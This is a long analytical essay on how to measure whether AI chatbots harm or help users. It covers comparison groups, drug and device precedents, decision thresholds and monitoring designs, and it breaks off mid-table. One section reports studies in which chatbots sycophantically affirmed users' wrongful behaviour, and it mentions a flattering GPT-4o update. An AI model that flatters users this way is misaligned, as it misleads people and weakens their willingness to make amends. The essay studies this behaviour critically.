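Even an accurate harm rate can't show whether people would be better off without a chatbot, because that depends on what they would do instead. Ben Tappin argues in *Are AI Chatbots Harmful or Beneficial?* (2026) that the choice of comparison can change the direction of a chatbot's effect as well as its size. An hour with a chatbot might be worse for someone than an hour with a close friend, but better than an hour alone with their worries. The same problem arises in medical research, where a drug can work better than a placebo but worse than the treatment patients already get.

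### Chatbots that take the user's side

Tappin's main example is *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026), which reports that 11 AI models affirmed users' actions 49% more often than humans did. The gap appears to be in percentage points, because when people answered general requests for advice and took a clear position, they endorsed the asker's behaviour 39% of the time, compared with about 87% for the models. The researchers also used 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly. They chose only posts where the forum had condemned the poster's behaviour, so the human rate of siding with the poster was zero by design. The models sided with the poster in 51% of cases.

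The human answers came from Reddit users and advice columnists. Tappin points out that most people would probably discuss a quarrel with someone they know, and a loyal friend may flatter them more than a stranger, or even a chatbot, would.

Cheng and colleagues then ran three experiments with 2,405 Americans. In two of them, people imagined being in a dispute and read a reply that either approved of their behaviour or criticised it. In the third, people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with an approving or a critical chatbot. The table shows how much the approving replies changed people's ratings, on a scale from 1 to 7, compared with the critical ones:

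| Experiment | People | Belief that they were in the right | Willingness to make amends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined dispute, warm or neutral tone | 804 | +2.04 | −1.45 |
| Imagined dispute, reply labelled as human or AI | 801 | +1.53 | −1.03 |
| Real conflict, live chat | 800 | +1.04 | −0.49 |

Neither the tone nor the label made a significant difference to these effects. In letters to the other person in the imagined dispute, 50% of people apologised or admitted fault after an approving reply, compared with 75% after a critical one. But people rated the approving replies more highly and were more willing to return for advice after receiving one.

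This is good evidence that an approving chatbot and a critical one have different effects, but it doesn't show how either compares with ordinary life. The researchers told the critical chatbot to regard the user's actions as "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable", which few friends would do. They included no neutral chatbot because people tended to read neutral answers as approval. In the live chats, people's belief that they were in the right averaged about 5.2 with the approving chatbot and 4.2 with the critical one. The approving chatbot made someone more self-righteous if talking to a frank sister would have left them at 4.5, but less so if talking to a loyal friend would have left them at 5.5.

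It's also unclear who should have apologised in the real conflicts, since the researchers deliberately asked about ambiguous ones. Someone who apologises less may have been less at fault.

The right comparison depends on who is deciding. A company choosing between a more and a less agreeable model needs a comparison like Cheng and colleagues', preferably with a milder critic. A user choosing between opening the chatbot and phoning a friend needs a comparison between the chatbot and the friend.

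### Therapy and loneliness

In *Randomized Trial of a Generative AI Chatbot for Mental Health Treatment* (2025), Michael Heinz and colleagues tested the therapy chatbot Therabot on 210 adults with symptoms of depression, anxiety or an eating disorder. Half used it for four weeks and the rest joined a waiting list. Among people with depression, scores on a 27-point questionnaire fell by an average of 6.1 points with Therabot and 2.6 points on the waiting list, so more than a third of the improvement also happened without the chatbot.

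The remaining 3.5 points may overstate the benefit, because being on a waiting list can make people feel worse. The trial also had no group that saw a therapist, yet Dartmouth's announcement, *First Therapy Chatbot Trial Yields Mental Health Benefits* (2025), highlighted that participants likened using Therabot to working with a therapist. A waiting list is still a realistic comparison for someone who faces months of waiting for treatment.

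Tappin describes experiments in the *Journal of Consumer Research* that show how much the alternative matters. In one, people spent 15 minutes talking to GPT-3, talking to an anonymous stranger online, watching YouTube or sitting with their thoughts. Loneliness fell by about the same amount after talking to GPT-3 or the stranger, and did not fall in the other two groups. In another, people who talked to GPT-4 every day for a week were less lonely on most days than people who didn't. Tappin criticises the researchers for excluding some participants based on answers given after the experiment, which can bias the results. None of the experiments compared the chatbot with time spent with friends or family.

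These findings are compatible with the trial in which giving up AI for two weeks made people less lonely. A chatbot could be better company than YouTube and still make people lonelier if it replaces human company.

Tappin adds that widespread use can change the alternatives themselves. For example, the friend you would have called may now be talking to a chatbot. The choice of comparison could also matter in court. The EU's AI Act bans certain manipulative systems that cause someone to take "a decision that they would not have otherwise taken" and are likely to do significant harm. Tappin found no explanation of "otherwise" in the Act or its guidelines. It could mean without AI, with a different version of the same AI, or with another source of information.

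### Gross and net harm

A chatbot's gross harm is the harm to everyone it makes worse off, and its net harm is that total minus the benefit to everyone it helps. Comparing rates of illness shows only the net effect.

Rates do set limits on the gross harm. Suppose a share *a* of users fall ill with the chatbot and a share *b* would have fallen ill without it. If the illness is rare and the chatbot does net harm:

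a − b ≤ share of users the chatbot makes ill ≤ a

For the invented chatbot, *a* is 0.21% and *b* is 0.20%, so it makes between 10,000 and 210,000 of its 100 million users ill each year. To reach the upper limit, it would also have to protect 200,000 others, which is implausible but consistent with the two rates.

Benefits can be as diffuse and as badly recorded as harms. Some of the best evidence of a diffuse benefit comes from the Swedish MASAI trial, in which Kristina Lång and colleagues randomly assigned about 106,000 women to breast screening with or without AI support. Radiologists found cancer in 6.4 of every 1,000 women with AI and 5.0 without it, and AI reduced the number of scans they had to read by 44%. A woman whose cancer radiologists found with AI can't know whether they would have missed it without AI. Finding more cancers isn't always good, because some would never have caused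 illness. In later results, women screened with AI had 12% fewer cancers diagnosed between screenings, but that difference could be due to chance.

The evidence that chatbots inform people also depends on the comparison. In experiments that Tappin reviews, people who used ChatGPT to explore crime rates and vaccine safety formed more accurate beliefs than people who looked up nothing, but their beliefs were no more accurate than those of people who searched the internet. When researchers compared chatbots with material written by experts, the results were mixed.

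### What a net gain does not settle

Suppose a chatbot gives 15,000 people a disorder and protects 25,000 others from it. The population is healthier overall, but that doesn't help the 15,000 or settle what the company owes them. There is a precedent in the compensation programme that the US Congress created in 1986 for people injured by childhood vaccines, after lawsuits had driven several manufacturers out of the market. A small tax on each dose pays for it. For certain injuries that begin within a set time after vaccination, the programme presumes that the vaccine was responsible unless there is evidence of another cause. Congress could therefore compensate the injured without concluding that vaccines did more harm than good.

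A net gain also doesn't justify a harm that the company could have avoided. The chatbot that gave Turkish students the answers might have been better than no help for some of them, but a version that gave hints avoided the average loss on the later exam. If a safer design costs little, the company should compare its chatbot with that design, because comparing it with a world without chatbots would make almost any fault look acceptable in a useful enough product.

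However, removing a harm can also reduce a benefit. A chatbot that stops discussing suicide might avoid some terrible answers but leave people who have nobody else to talk to without support. The company would need to measure both effects before calling the harm avoidable.

### Bendectin

Drug companies have also withdrawn useful products over harms that better evidence did not confirm. One example is Bendectin, which went on sale in the United States in 1956 as a treatment for nausea in pregnancy. At the drug's peak, up to a quarter of pregnant American women took it (Slaughter, Hearns-Stokes and colleagues, 2014, *FDA Approval of Doxylamine–Pyridoxine Therapy for Use in Pregnancy*).

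From the late 1960s, letters in medical journals linked Bendectin to birth defects. After thalidomide and DES, the suspicion was reasonable. News stories followed, and law firms advertised for clients. In 1980 an FDA advisory committee reviewed 13 studies, of which eleven found no link and two suggested a weak one with heart defects and cleft palate. The committee unanimously concluded that the data as a whole showed no association, but recommended more research and narrower use.

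Merrell Dow, the manufacturer, stopped selling Bendectin in June 1983, when it faced more than 300 lawsuits. Its insurance cost $10 million a year, only $3 million less than its total income from the drug. In *Determination That Bendectin Was Not Withdrawn From Sale* (1999), the FDA confirmed that the company had not withdrawn the drug for reasons of safety or effectiveness.

So many women took the drug that thousands of them would have had babies with birth defects anyway. Brent (1995) estimates in *Bendectin* that 30 million exposed pregnancies would produce about 10,000 babies with limb defects by chance alone. Brent testified for the manufacturer in four lawsuits, but the review rests largely on other researchers' data. One study of 31,564 newborns found no overall increase in major defects after exposure to Bendectin. It did find significant links with three of the 58 types of defect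 it examined, including a fivefold increase in unusually small heads. We would expect about three false alarms from 58 tests at the 5% level, but someone who saw only those three results might have thought the drug was dangerous.

The two doctors who had first raised the alarm about thalidomide testified on opposite sides, William McBride for the families and Widukind Lenz for the company.

An analysis of 27 studies eventually put the relative risk of any birth defect at 0.95, with a confidence interval of 0.88 to 1.04. The national rate of birth defects also did not fall after the withdrawal. That is strong evidence against a large effect, but not against a small one. If a quarter of pregnant women take a drug that raises the risk by 4%, the national rate rises by only 1%, which would be easy to miss but could still mean about 1,000 more affected babies a year.

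Losing the drug may have harmed women. Slaughter and colleagues report that hospital stays for nausea and vomiting in pregnancy rose from 7 per 1,000 births in 1974–1980 to 15 or 16 in 1981–1987. With about 3.7 million births a year, the increase amounts to roughly 30,000 extra stays annually. *The Leading Concerns of American Women with Nausea and Vomiting of Pregnancy* reports that Canada, where doctors continued to prescribe the drug, had no such rise. Some women may also have ended pregnancies because they feared they had harmed the fetus, though the evidence for this is anecdotal.

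This harm is itself statistical, and the evidence for it is imperfect. The later period begins two years before the withdrawal, although use had already started to fall, and hospitals may have changed whom they admitted. The drug's benefit is also uncertain. In *8-Way Randomized Controlled Trial of Doxylamine, Pyridoxine and Dicyclomine*, Zhang and Persaud (2017) recovered the unpublished results of a 1970s trial. Doctors judged the two-ingredient version at least moderately effective for 78% of women, compared with 57% for a placebo. But the analysis left out almost a third of the participants, and Zhang and Persaud conclude that nobody should rely on the results. The FDA had a newer placebo-controlled trial when it approved the same combination, under the name Diclegis, in 2013.

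A later study, *In utero exposure to antiemetic and risk of adult-onset colorectal cancer* (Murphy, Cirillo and colleagues, 2023), followed 18,751 people born in California between 1959 and 1967. Those whose mothers had taken the original Bendectin were about three times as likely as the others to develop bowel cancer in adulthood. Only 12 of the exposed people had the cancer, so other studies need to confirm the result. The researchers suspect dicyclomine, an ingredient that Diclegis does not contain. Prescrire, a French drug bulletin, describes a Canadian study that found roughly 7% more major birth defects among about 45,000 children exposed to the two current ingredients, possibly because of bias. The evidence in 1983 did not justify the lawsuits' claims, but studies of newborns could not have shown that the drug was free of delayed harms.

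### Silicone breast implants

The alarm over silicone breast implants began with case reports too. In 1982 doctors described three Australian women with implants who had developed connective tissue disease, a group of illnesses that includes lupus and scleroderma. By the end of the decade about a million American women had implants, so some would have developed these diseases by coincidence.

The FDA restricted silicone breast implants in 1992 while manufacturers gathered evidence of their safety. The moratorium lasted 14 years, according to *Saline Breast Implant Associated With Inflammatory Arthritis and Positive Antinuclear Antibodies (ANA)*. Kerger, Bernal and colleagues (2016), in *Halo and spillover effect illustrations for selected beneficial medical devices and drugs*, estimate that new implants fell from 130,000 in 1990 to 53,000 in 1992. Removals rose from 12,000 a year in 1990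 to 38,000 in 1994. Kerger and colleagues, who work for consulting firms, blame fear for unnecessary operations. Some women would have needed a removal anyway because implants can rupture or harden. Dow Corning, a leading manufacturer, filed for bankruptcy in 1995.

The early studies were reassuring but small. In 1994, researchers at the Mayo Clinic compared 749 women who had breast implants with 1,498 who didn't, and found a relative risk of 1.06 for connective tissue disease. The confidence interval ran from 0.34 to 2.97, so the risk could have been almost three times as high. In a Sydney study described in *Systemic Sclerosis and Silicone Breast Implant*, four women with scleroderma (1.59%) had implants, as did five women without it (1.73%).

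A combined analysis published in 2000 found no link between implants and disease, but it left out the largest study, which had relied on women's own reports of their illnesses. *Polyarteritis Nodosa Presenting as Digital Gangrene and Breast Lesion* gives that study's relative risk as 1.25 among 395,543 female health professionals, with a confidence interval of 1.08 to 1.41. *Two hundreds cases of ASIA syndrome following silicone implants* argues that including the study would have produced a significant relative risk of 1.3. But the women answered the questionnaires after the publicity about implants had begun, and those with implants may have been quicker to attribute their symptoms to a disease.

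*Breast Implant-Associated Immunological Disorders* describes a newer comparison, based on medical diagnoses, of 24,652 women with implants and 98,604 without. Women with implants were 45% more likely to have an autoimmune or rheumatic disorder, but they may also have differed in other ways or seen doctors more often. Gichuru, Raj and Gorantla (2024) still call the link contentious in *Connective Tissue and Autoimmune Diseases Associated With Postsurgical Breast Augmentation*. The evidence counts against the epidemic many people feared in the early 1990s but doesn't exclude a modest increase in risk.

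Researchers did confirm a different danger from implants, a rare cancer of the immune system called anaplastic large cell lymphoma. The FDA warned of a possible link in 2011. In a Dutch study from 2018, 32 of 43 women with this lymphoma in the breast had implants, compared with one of 146 women with other breast lymphomas. The researchers estimated one extra case before age 75 for about every 7,000 women with implants. Most cases involve textured implants, and the manufacturer Allergan recalled its textured models in 2019.

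As with DES and asbestos, the rare disease was much easier to trace than a common one. Among a million women, the Dutch estimate implies about 145 extra lymphomas. If 1% of those women would have developed connective tissue disease anyway, a relative risk of 1.25 would add 2,500 cases, and researchers would still disagree about whether the increase was real.

### Social media and teenagers

Researchers have far more data on social media but still can't agree on what small numbers mean. In *The Anxious Generation* (2024), the psychologist Jonathan Haidt argues that smartphones and social media are a major cause of the rise in teenage depression since the early 2010s. In 2019, Amy Orben and Andrew Przybylski analysed surveys of about 355,000 teenagers and found that digital technology use explained at most 0.4% of the variation in well-being. In one of the surveys, wearing glasses was more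 strongly associated with lower well-being than technology use was.

Jean Twenge, Haidt and colleagues replied that this average combined social media with television and girls with boys. They put the correlation between girls' social media use and poor mental health at about 0.2, which corresponds to 4% of the variation.

Both figures sound tiny, but they can represent many people. Suppose 10% of teenagers are depressed, and that both symptoms and time online follow bell curves. A heavier user here is one standard deviation above average:

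| | 0.4% of variation | 4% of variation |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation | 0.06 | 0.20 |
| Average users who are depressed | 10.0% | 9.5% |
| Heavier users who are depressed | 11.1% | 13.5% |

Even the smaller correlation gives heavier users an 11% higher risk, more than twice the increase assumed for the invented chatbot. If social media causes that difference, it matters, so Haidt can call the association too large to ignore. But a correlation of 0.06 can easily arise for other reasons, as the result for glasses suggests, so his critics can call it too small to trust. Candice Odgers, another psychologist, argues that teenagers who already have mental health problems use social media differently.

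Experiments have not settled whether social media harms mental health. Hunt Allcott and colleagues paid adults to leave Facebook or Instagram for six weeks before the 2020 US election. Compared with people who left for only one week, those who left Facebook improved their emotional state by 0.06 standard deviations, and those who left Instagram by 0.04. In 2024, Christopher Ferguson combined 27 experiments and found an average effect of about 0.09, which was not significantly different from zero.

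Haidt objects that a teenager who quits alone loses touch with friends who stay online, so these experiments can't show what would happen if a whole school quit. Like Tappin's point, his objection is about comparisons, and it favours studies of whole groups, such as the one that found worse mental health after Facebook arrived at American colleges. Despite the disagreement, Australia has since December 2025 required major platforms to keep under-16s from holding accounts.

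### How much evidence is enough to act?

The evidence needed depends on what someone plans to do with it. Let *p* be the probability that a suspected harm is real, *H* the harm that an action would prevent each year if it is, and *C* the yearly cost of the action in the same units. Acting is worthwhile on average if:

p > C ÷ H

Suppose researchers suspect that the invented chatbot causes 10,000 extra cases a year. The company could make it less flattering or withdraw it:

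| Action | Cases prevented if the suspicion is right | Yearly cost, as an equivalent number of cases | Act if the probability of harm exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Make the chatbot less flattering | 3,000 | 300 | 10% |
| Withdraw the chatbot | 10,000 | 8,000 | 80% |

At a probability of 20%, the company should change the chatbot but keep it on the market. DES is at the other extreme, because patients would have lost almost nothing by stopping it once the 1953 trial had shown that it didn't prevent miscarriage. Even a slight suspicion of harm was therefore reason enough to stop.

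It also matters whether a decision can be reversed. Suppose a two-year study would settle the question. At a 20% probability of harm, keeping the chatbot available until then would lead to an expected 4,000 extra cases, while withdrawing it would cause a loss equivalent to 16,000 cases. If the chatbot then stayed off the market for 30 years, as Bendectin did in the United States, the loss would reach the equivalent of 240,000 cases, even if the study cleared it. OpenAI could withdraw its flattering GPT-4o update on fairly weak evidence partly because it still had the previous version.

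Waiting for stronger evidence of a delayed harm can be irreversible, because nobody can undo the exposure that builds up while researchers study the harm. A long delay is therefore a reason to take precautions on weaker evidence if they require little money or effort. It doesn't justify accepting every claim about future harm, because people could invent one for any product.

All these figures are hard to estimate, and the people estimating them often have something to gain. A company may exaggerate the cost of a change, and a lawyer or campaigner may exaggerate the probability of harm. Writing the estimates down at least shows what these people disagree about.

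### What would count against a claimed harm?

A study that finds no significant difference isn't enough to rule out a small harm. If someone claims that a chatbot raises the risk of a disorder by 5%, a relative risk of 1.00 with a confidence interval from 0.70 to 1.43 is no evidence against the claim. An interval from 0.98 to 1.02 would be evidence against it, provided that users and non-users were otherwise similar. An interval that narrow requires almost 20,000 cases in each group. For a disorder that affects 2 in 1,000 people a year, researchers would have to follow nearly 10 million users and as many non-users for a year.

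Smaller studies can test other consequences of the claim. If the chatbot causes the disorder, the risk should usually change after companies alter the suspected feature, allowing for the time the disorder takes to appear. Researchers can also check an illness that the chatbot could hardly affect, such as appendicitis. If users also have 5% more appendicitis, they probably differ from non-users in their health or in how often they see a doctor, and the 5% rise in the disorder is much weaker evidence that the chatbot causes it.

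Someone who claims a delayed harm should say in advance how long they expect it to take to appear. If they predict cases within five years and a large, careful study finds none after ten, the claim has failed. Extending the prediction to 15 years would make it a new claim, which needs its own evidence.

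## What would monitoring that catches these harms require?

Finding the invented chatbot's 10,000 extra cases would take data on use, which companies hold, data on health, which hospitals and survey agencies hold, and a comparison group. The main proposals differ in which of these they supply:

| Method | Harms it could detect | Who would run it | Cost | Privacy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Incident reports | Acute harms, including unexpected ones | A government agency | Staff to read and investigate reports | Exposes details of the people harmed |
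| Usage totals | None alone, but every rate needs them | Companies | Low, because companies already have the data | Little risk if the groups are large |
| AI questions in health surveys | Fairly large changes in common problems | Statistics agencies | Low for an existing survey | Participants choose what to reveal |
| Linked usage and health records | Small or delayed changes in diagnosed illness | Health researchers and companies | High | The greatest risk, because it joins two sensitive records |
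| Staggered release | Small changes that appear within months | Companies, with outside researchers | Moderate | Depends on what researchers measure |
| Regular work without AI | Loss of professional skill | Hospitals and other employers | Staff time | Exposes workers' performance |

### Reporting systems

Reporting is the most developed of these ideas. *Adverse Event Reporting for AI* (2025), a brief from Stanford University's institute for human-centred AI (HAI), proposes a system for collecting accounts of failures, misuse and unexpected behaviour from developers and users. It warns against repeating the experience of social media, where platforms had no duty to monitor or report harms systematically, so policymakers knew little about those harms until there was a crisis. The brief argues that a reporting system could start small and would not necessarily need a new agency or massive spending.

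Bommasani and colleagues give more detail in their report for California, which shares some authors with the Stanford brief. Developers would have to report certain events, and users could choose to. The agency would start with a short, tightly defined list of harms, because earlier systems with broad criteria collected too many unimportant reports. It would revise the list as it learned, and would pass each report to a regulator that already had authority over the subject.

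They expect this to cost less than other forms of oversight, since companies would pay only when something went wrong. But they cite an estimate that a US system for reporting cyberattacks will cost the government billions of dollars over ten years, though that system covers far more organisations than an AI one would. Some evidence suggests that people often fail to report even when the law requires it. Reporting works best when companies and regulators both want to solve the problem, but a company may be reluctant to report emotional dependence on a product it wants people to keep using.

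Sidhu and colleagues have drafted a form for such a system. Reporters must give the model's version and can mark dates and numbers as known, estimated or unknown, then correct them later. The form has optional fields for the numbers of users and non-users affected, but none for the total number of people who used the AI system. It also defines an incident's end as the date when the AI system returned to normal, although a user could stay ill for years afterwards.

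Even a well-designed form would miss a small rise in a common problem. Suppose 5% of patients with the disorder report it as a possible effect of the chatbot. With the 10,000 extra cases, the agency would receive 10,500 reports a year instead of 10,000. It would also receive 10,500 if the chatbot had no effect but patients' willingness to report rose slightly, to 5.25%. Bommasani and colleagues accept that reporting complements randomised trials and large studies but can't replace them.

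### Counting use

Calculating rates of harm would require companies to publish how many people use each model and for how long. They disclose little of this now. In the 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index, which Bommasani and colleagues cite, developers averaged 15% for openness about how people use their models and what effects this has, the lowest average of any area.

Companies would need to give separate figures for each age group, because the overall rate of a problem can fall without anyone becoming safer. Suppose 1% of teenage users and 0.1% of adult users have some problem. If teenagers fall from 20% of users to 10%, the overall rate drops from 0.28% to 0.19%. Companies would also need to separate the figures by model version, so that a faulty one stands out, and by broad purpose, so that growth in coding doesn't hide a change in personal conversations.

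Age is the most sensitive of these because a company has to find it out. California's SB 1119, a 2026 law on children's use of chatbots, already pushes companies to do so. *Adam's Law* (Eichen and Leong, 2026) explains that operators must either determine every user's age or apply the protections for minors to everyone. Checking identity documents would give a company accurate age groups but also a new store of personal data. If the company needs ages only for statistics, it could ask a random sample of users for their age range.

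Companies would also have to count the same things. OpenAI has published the share of weekly users who show signs of distress, while the study of Claude gave rates per conversation for a different set of problems. A common standard could specify the unit, the definition of each problem and how to measure a classifier's errors. Models that people download and run themselves are harder to cover, because their developers may never see how they are used. Bommasani and colleagues suggest collecting figures from the websites that distribute or run such models. Download counts still wouldn't show how many people use a model or what they use it for.

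Independent researchers also face legal obstacles. Companies' terms of service often prohibit safety research, and in March 2024 more than 350 AI researchers and advocates signed a letter asking for protection from bans and lawsuits. That protection would help outside testers but wouldn't give them usage data. The EU's Digital Services Act sets a precedent by letting approved researchers request data from very large online platforms and search engines, but it was not designed for chatbots and does not automatically cover them.

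### Queries that return only totals

Researchers don't need to read anyone's conversations to get these figures. They can send a question to the data:

1. The researchers write a program that counts, for example, how many users aged 18 to 24 spent over an hour a day with a particular model.
2. They test it on invented records with the same format as the real ones.
3. The company runs the program on its own computers.
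4. A reviewer checks the results and removes very small groups, and the researchers receive only the remaining totals.

Sentinel, the American drug safety network, works in much the same way. To check that a company hasn't altered the records, researchers could create test accounts, use them for a known number of hours and see whether the totals include that use.

Totals can still reveal private facts. Suppose one query finds 41 users in a town who have discussed suicide, and another finds 40 after excluding people born on a particular date. Anyone who knows that only one user in the town has that birthday can tell that this user has discussed suicide. Withholding totals for small groups doesn't prevent this, because both totals are fairly large.

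Differential privacy is a mathematical defence against this. The company adds a small random number to each total, chosen so that one person's data can barely affect the result. For any possible result, the rule is:

Probability with the person's data ≤ e^ε × probability without it

A smaller ε (epsilon) gives more privacy. At ε = 0.1, including a person raises the probability of any result by at most about 11%. When each person adds at most one to a count, a standard method gives a typical error of about 14 people. An error of that size would make the town's figures nearly useless but would hardly affect a count of a million.

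The protection weakens with each query. If a company published such a count weekly for a year, the values of ε could add up to 5.2, and the limit on the change in probability would rise from a factor of 1.11 to about 180. The company could instead limit the total ε for the year to 1 and divide it among the 52 weeks. Each count would then have a typical error of about 74 people, which is still tiny compared with a national total.

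None of this protects the original records from a hacker, a court order or a curious employee. Sidhu and colleagues cite research in which attackers recovered sensitive information from supposedly anonymous data, and they note that keeping detailed logs conflicts with protecting privacy. For most studies of slow harm, a company could delete the conversations on its normal schedule and keep only the dates, hours and model versions.

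Hospitals need shared queries for a different reason: one hospital's data can hide a fault. *Healthcare AI as Critical Digital Health Infrastructure* describes a model that read chest X-rays for signs of pneumonia. Researchers trained it on images from two hospital systems, one with a pneumonia rate of 34% and the other 1%, and it partly learned to recognise where an image came from. At those hospitals it ranked a patient with pneumonia above one without it 93% of the time. At a third hospital this fell to 82%, a drop that neither of the original hospitals could have discovered alone.

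Kellogg and colleagues propose that hospitals form networks to monitor language models together without sharing patients' data or the models. Every hospital would have to record its use of AI in the same format. Nobody has settled who would pay for these networks or what legal powers they would need.

### Measuring people's health

Usage totals don't measure illness. The cheapest way to connect the two is to add a few questions about AI use to a national health survey. Suppose an agency interviews 27,000 adults a year, roughly as many as the US National Health Interview Survey, and 57% of them use AI for personal purposes. If 5% of non-users had depression, the survey could reliably detect a rate of about 5.75% among users. The agency would have to combine about nine years of interviews to detect a rate of 5.25%, and those years would cover many different AI models. A survey that interviews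 different people each year also can't show whether the depression or the AI use came first.

A cohort study can show this because it follows the same people for years. Adding AI questions to an existing cohort costs much less than starting a new one. Britain's Our Future Health, for example, aims to recruit up to five million adults who agree to let researchers see their health records. If researchers followed people for five years, about 1% of non-users would develop the disorder, and detecting the invented chatbot's 5% effect would require about 640,000 people in each group instead of 3.2 million.

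People misjudge how much they use chatbots, so a better study would, with their consent, link their health records to the company's usage data. The company and the health service could each replace names and birth dates with codes made from the same secret key. A separate organisation would match the codes and let researchers analyse the combined records without seeing names. From the company, the researchers would need only hours of use, dates and model versions, not conversations.

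At least some users will agree to share their usage data. Zhao and colleagues report that in the trial that paid people to give up AI, 442 of the 625 participants answered the final survey, and 326 of them shared their ChatGPT usage data. These people had already volunteered for a study of their AI use, so the general public might be less willing. If the heaviest users were the most likely to refuse, the linked data would miss the people at greatest risk.

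Health records don't show whether doctors are losing skill. Kellogg and colleagues recommend that professionals regularly practise important tasks without AI to stay proficient, and hospitals could use those sessions to measure skill. Suppose doctors normally find a growth in 28% of colonoscopies without AI. Detecting a fall to 25% would take about 3,400 examinations in each of the two periods compared. One doctor could not do that many in a few months, but 100 doctors could do 34 each. Hospitals should assign the AI-free examinations at random so that doctors don't choose the easy ones. They would also have to accept that, if the AI works, some patients will miss its benefit.

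### Staggered releases

A company could create its own comparison group by keeping a random 2% of users on the old model for three months after releasing a new one, then comparing the two groups' health. Companies already run similar tests of updates on a share of users, but OpenAI's test of its flattering GPT-4o update measured whether people liked it. A health comparison would need different questions and more time.

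The main advantage of a staggered release is its scale. Earlier trials were too small to detect a shift of 0.03 standard deviations, which can mean a 5% rise in a common illness. A comparison with 17,400 people in each group could detect it, and releasing a new version to 2% of 100 million users would reach two million. But a staggered release would not show whether people are better off without the chatbot, because everyone in it uses some version.

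The ethical objection to staggering releases is that companies would be experimenting on people. In 2012 Facebook altered the news feeds of about 689,000 users to see whether more positive or negative posts would affect their mood. When the results appeared in 2014, many people were angry that Facebook had not asked for specific consent, and the journal that published the study expressed concern about this. A company that releases an untested model to everyone also exposes people to unknown effects, but it learns much less and puts more people at risk. That is a good argument for staggering releases, but companies would still need to tell users about the experiment and let them leave it.

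Keeping some users on the old model for comparison is hard to justify if the company already has good reason to think the new one is safer. The company should not leave anyone with a version that it knows gives dangerous answers about suicide. It should also agree in advance to stop the comparison if one group does clearly worse.

Replacing a model can itself cause harm. Boles (2026), in *Chatbot attachment issues*, reports on a study in which some users grieved when an AI companion's personality changed. With a staggered release, evaluators could measure that grief by comparing users who have the new model with those who still have the old one. A simultaneous release would leave no comparison group. But even with a staggered release, the three-month comparison might mix brief distress about the change with the lasting effect of the new model.

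Running two models also costs money, and few companies would keep an old one for years. To detect slow harms, it would be more practical to withhold a feature, such as the chatbot's memory of personal conversations, from one group and give both groups every new model.

### What existing rules would reveal

California comes closest to a public count of a mental health problem among chatbot users. The California Legislature's *Companion chatbots* (2025), usually called SB 243, covers systems that can meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship, which probably includes general chatbots such as ChatGPT. From July 1, 2027, operators must tell the state's Office of Suicide Prevention each year how many times they referred users to a crisis service in the previous calendar year. They must also describe their procedures for handling users' suicidal thoughts. The office will publish data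 from these reports.

The reports may include "only" the items listed in the law, which do not include the number of users. If one company sends 100,000 referrals for 10 million users and another sends 50,000 for one million, the second sends five times as many per user. Even knowing these rates would not show which chatbot is safer, because the second company might be better at recognising people in danger. Operators must use "evidence-based methods" to measure suicidal thoughts, but the reports don't include the methods' error rates.

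An earlier version of the bill would have provided more information, because it required companies to count how often they detected suicidal thoughts and how often the chatbot raised the subject, and to undergo independent audits. ArcaMax reports that critics thought the final bill was much weaker after industry input, and that several child safety and medical groups withdrew their support. They particularly objected to waiting until 2027 for the yearly reports.

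In September 2026, SB 1119 strengthened protections for children by setting time limits for minors and requiring operators to alert parents if a chatbot detects a threat of self-harm, according to Lecher (2026), in *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media*. The bill also provided for independent audits, but these check whether a company follows the rules, not whether its users are well. In *SB 1119 (Padilla)* (2026), an analysis of the April version, the Senate Committee on Appropriations expected "major" annual costs to the government just for the Attorney General to publish a report on the audits.

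Health regulators have more suitable powers but cover fewer products. The FDA can order the makers of certain medical devices to study them after release, usually for up to three years. In September 2025 it asked for public comments on how to measure AI devices' performance in everyday use, and it has since sought advice on devices that use generative AI. A chatbot that its maker doesn't intend to diagnose or treat illness generally falls outside these rules, even if millions of people discuss their health with it.

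Britain's AI Security Institute has studied ordinary use more directly. Its researchers ran the four-week trial of warm and cold chatbots. In December 2025, the institute reported that about a third of the British adults it surveyed had used AI for emotional support or social interaction in the past year, and about 4% did so every day. If it repeated the survey each year with questions about health, it could track both use and well-being.

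### A monitoring plan for emotional dependence

Emotional dependence on a chatbot is a good test of these methods because it develops gradually, is hard to define and may be good for business. Suppose the invented chatbot has 10 million adult users who discuss personal matters with it every week. By default, it speaks warmly, remembers their problems and sends them friendly messages. The company and a regulator want to know whether these companion features make people dependent.

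The plan counts someone as dependent on a chatbot only if they have neglected sleep, work or other people because of it, and have also either tried and failed to cut down or felt severe distress without it. They must meet this definition in two surveys three months apart, so that one bad week doesn't count. Clinicians would interview a sample of participants to check the questionnaire. The definition requires more than affection because of the evidence in *Psychologists challenge a common assumption about how people get attached to AI* (Dolan, 2026), which describes a review of 12 studies. The review found that people can form meaningful bonds with chatbots and robots, but the studies did not show that these bonds amount to true psychological attachment or a distinct addiction.

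The company would publish the number of adults who have personal conversations with the chatbot each week, by age group and model version. Researchers would use this total to estimate how many people any increase in harm affects. Minors would need a separate study with extra safeguards.

**Comparison group.** The researchers would invite adults who had recently begun having personal conversations with the chatbot, and randomly turn off the companion features for half of those who agreed. Choosing new users avoids taking a companion away from people already attached to it. Comparing users with non-users would be pointless, because non-users can't be dependent on a chatbot. To learn whether the chatbot as a whole makes people lonelier, the researchers would need another trial, like Zhao and colleagues', in which some people stop using it.

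**Length of follow-up.** Participants would answer surveys at the start and after three, six, nine and twelve months. Researchers would also check consenting participants' health records for three years, in case depression or other problems appeared later.

**Detectable effect.** Suppose 2% of people without the companion features are dependent at the end of the year. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise to 2.5%, the researchers would need about 13,800 people in each group to finish the study. An earlier study of companion chatbot users reached 37% of its participants again after about a year. At that rate, they would have to recruit about 75,000 people. Paying each of them $10 for each of five surveys would cost up to $3.75 million, plus staff.

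A rise from 2% to 2.5% would mean 50,000 more dependent people among the 10 million. A rise to 2.1% would still mean 10,000 more, but the study would have less than a one-in-ten chance of detecting it. The company could instead turn the features off for a much larger random group, after telling users and letting them opt out, and use a classifier to search its logs for signs of dependence. The classifier's false alarms should be about equally common in both groups and mostly cancel out, so they matter less than in a simple count. If the classifier caught 80% of dependent users and wrongly flagged 1% of the others, detecting the smaller rise would take about 1.3 million people in total. If warm conversations contained more of the language that triggers false alarms, the false alarms would not cancel out, so clinicians would have to check a sample from each group.

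**Threshold for action.** The company would agree to these rules before the study began:

| Difference in dependence after a year | Action |
|---|---|
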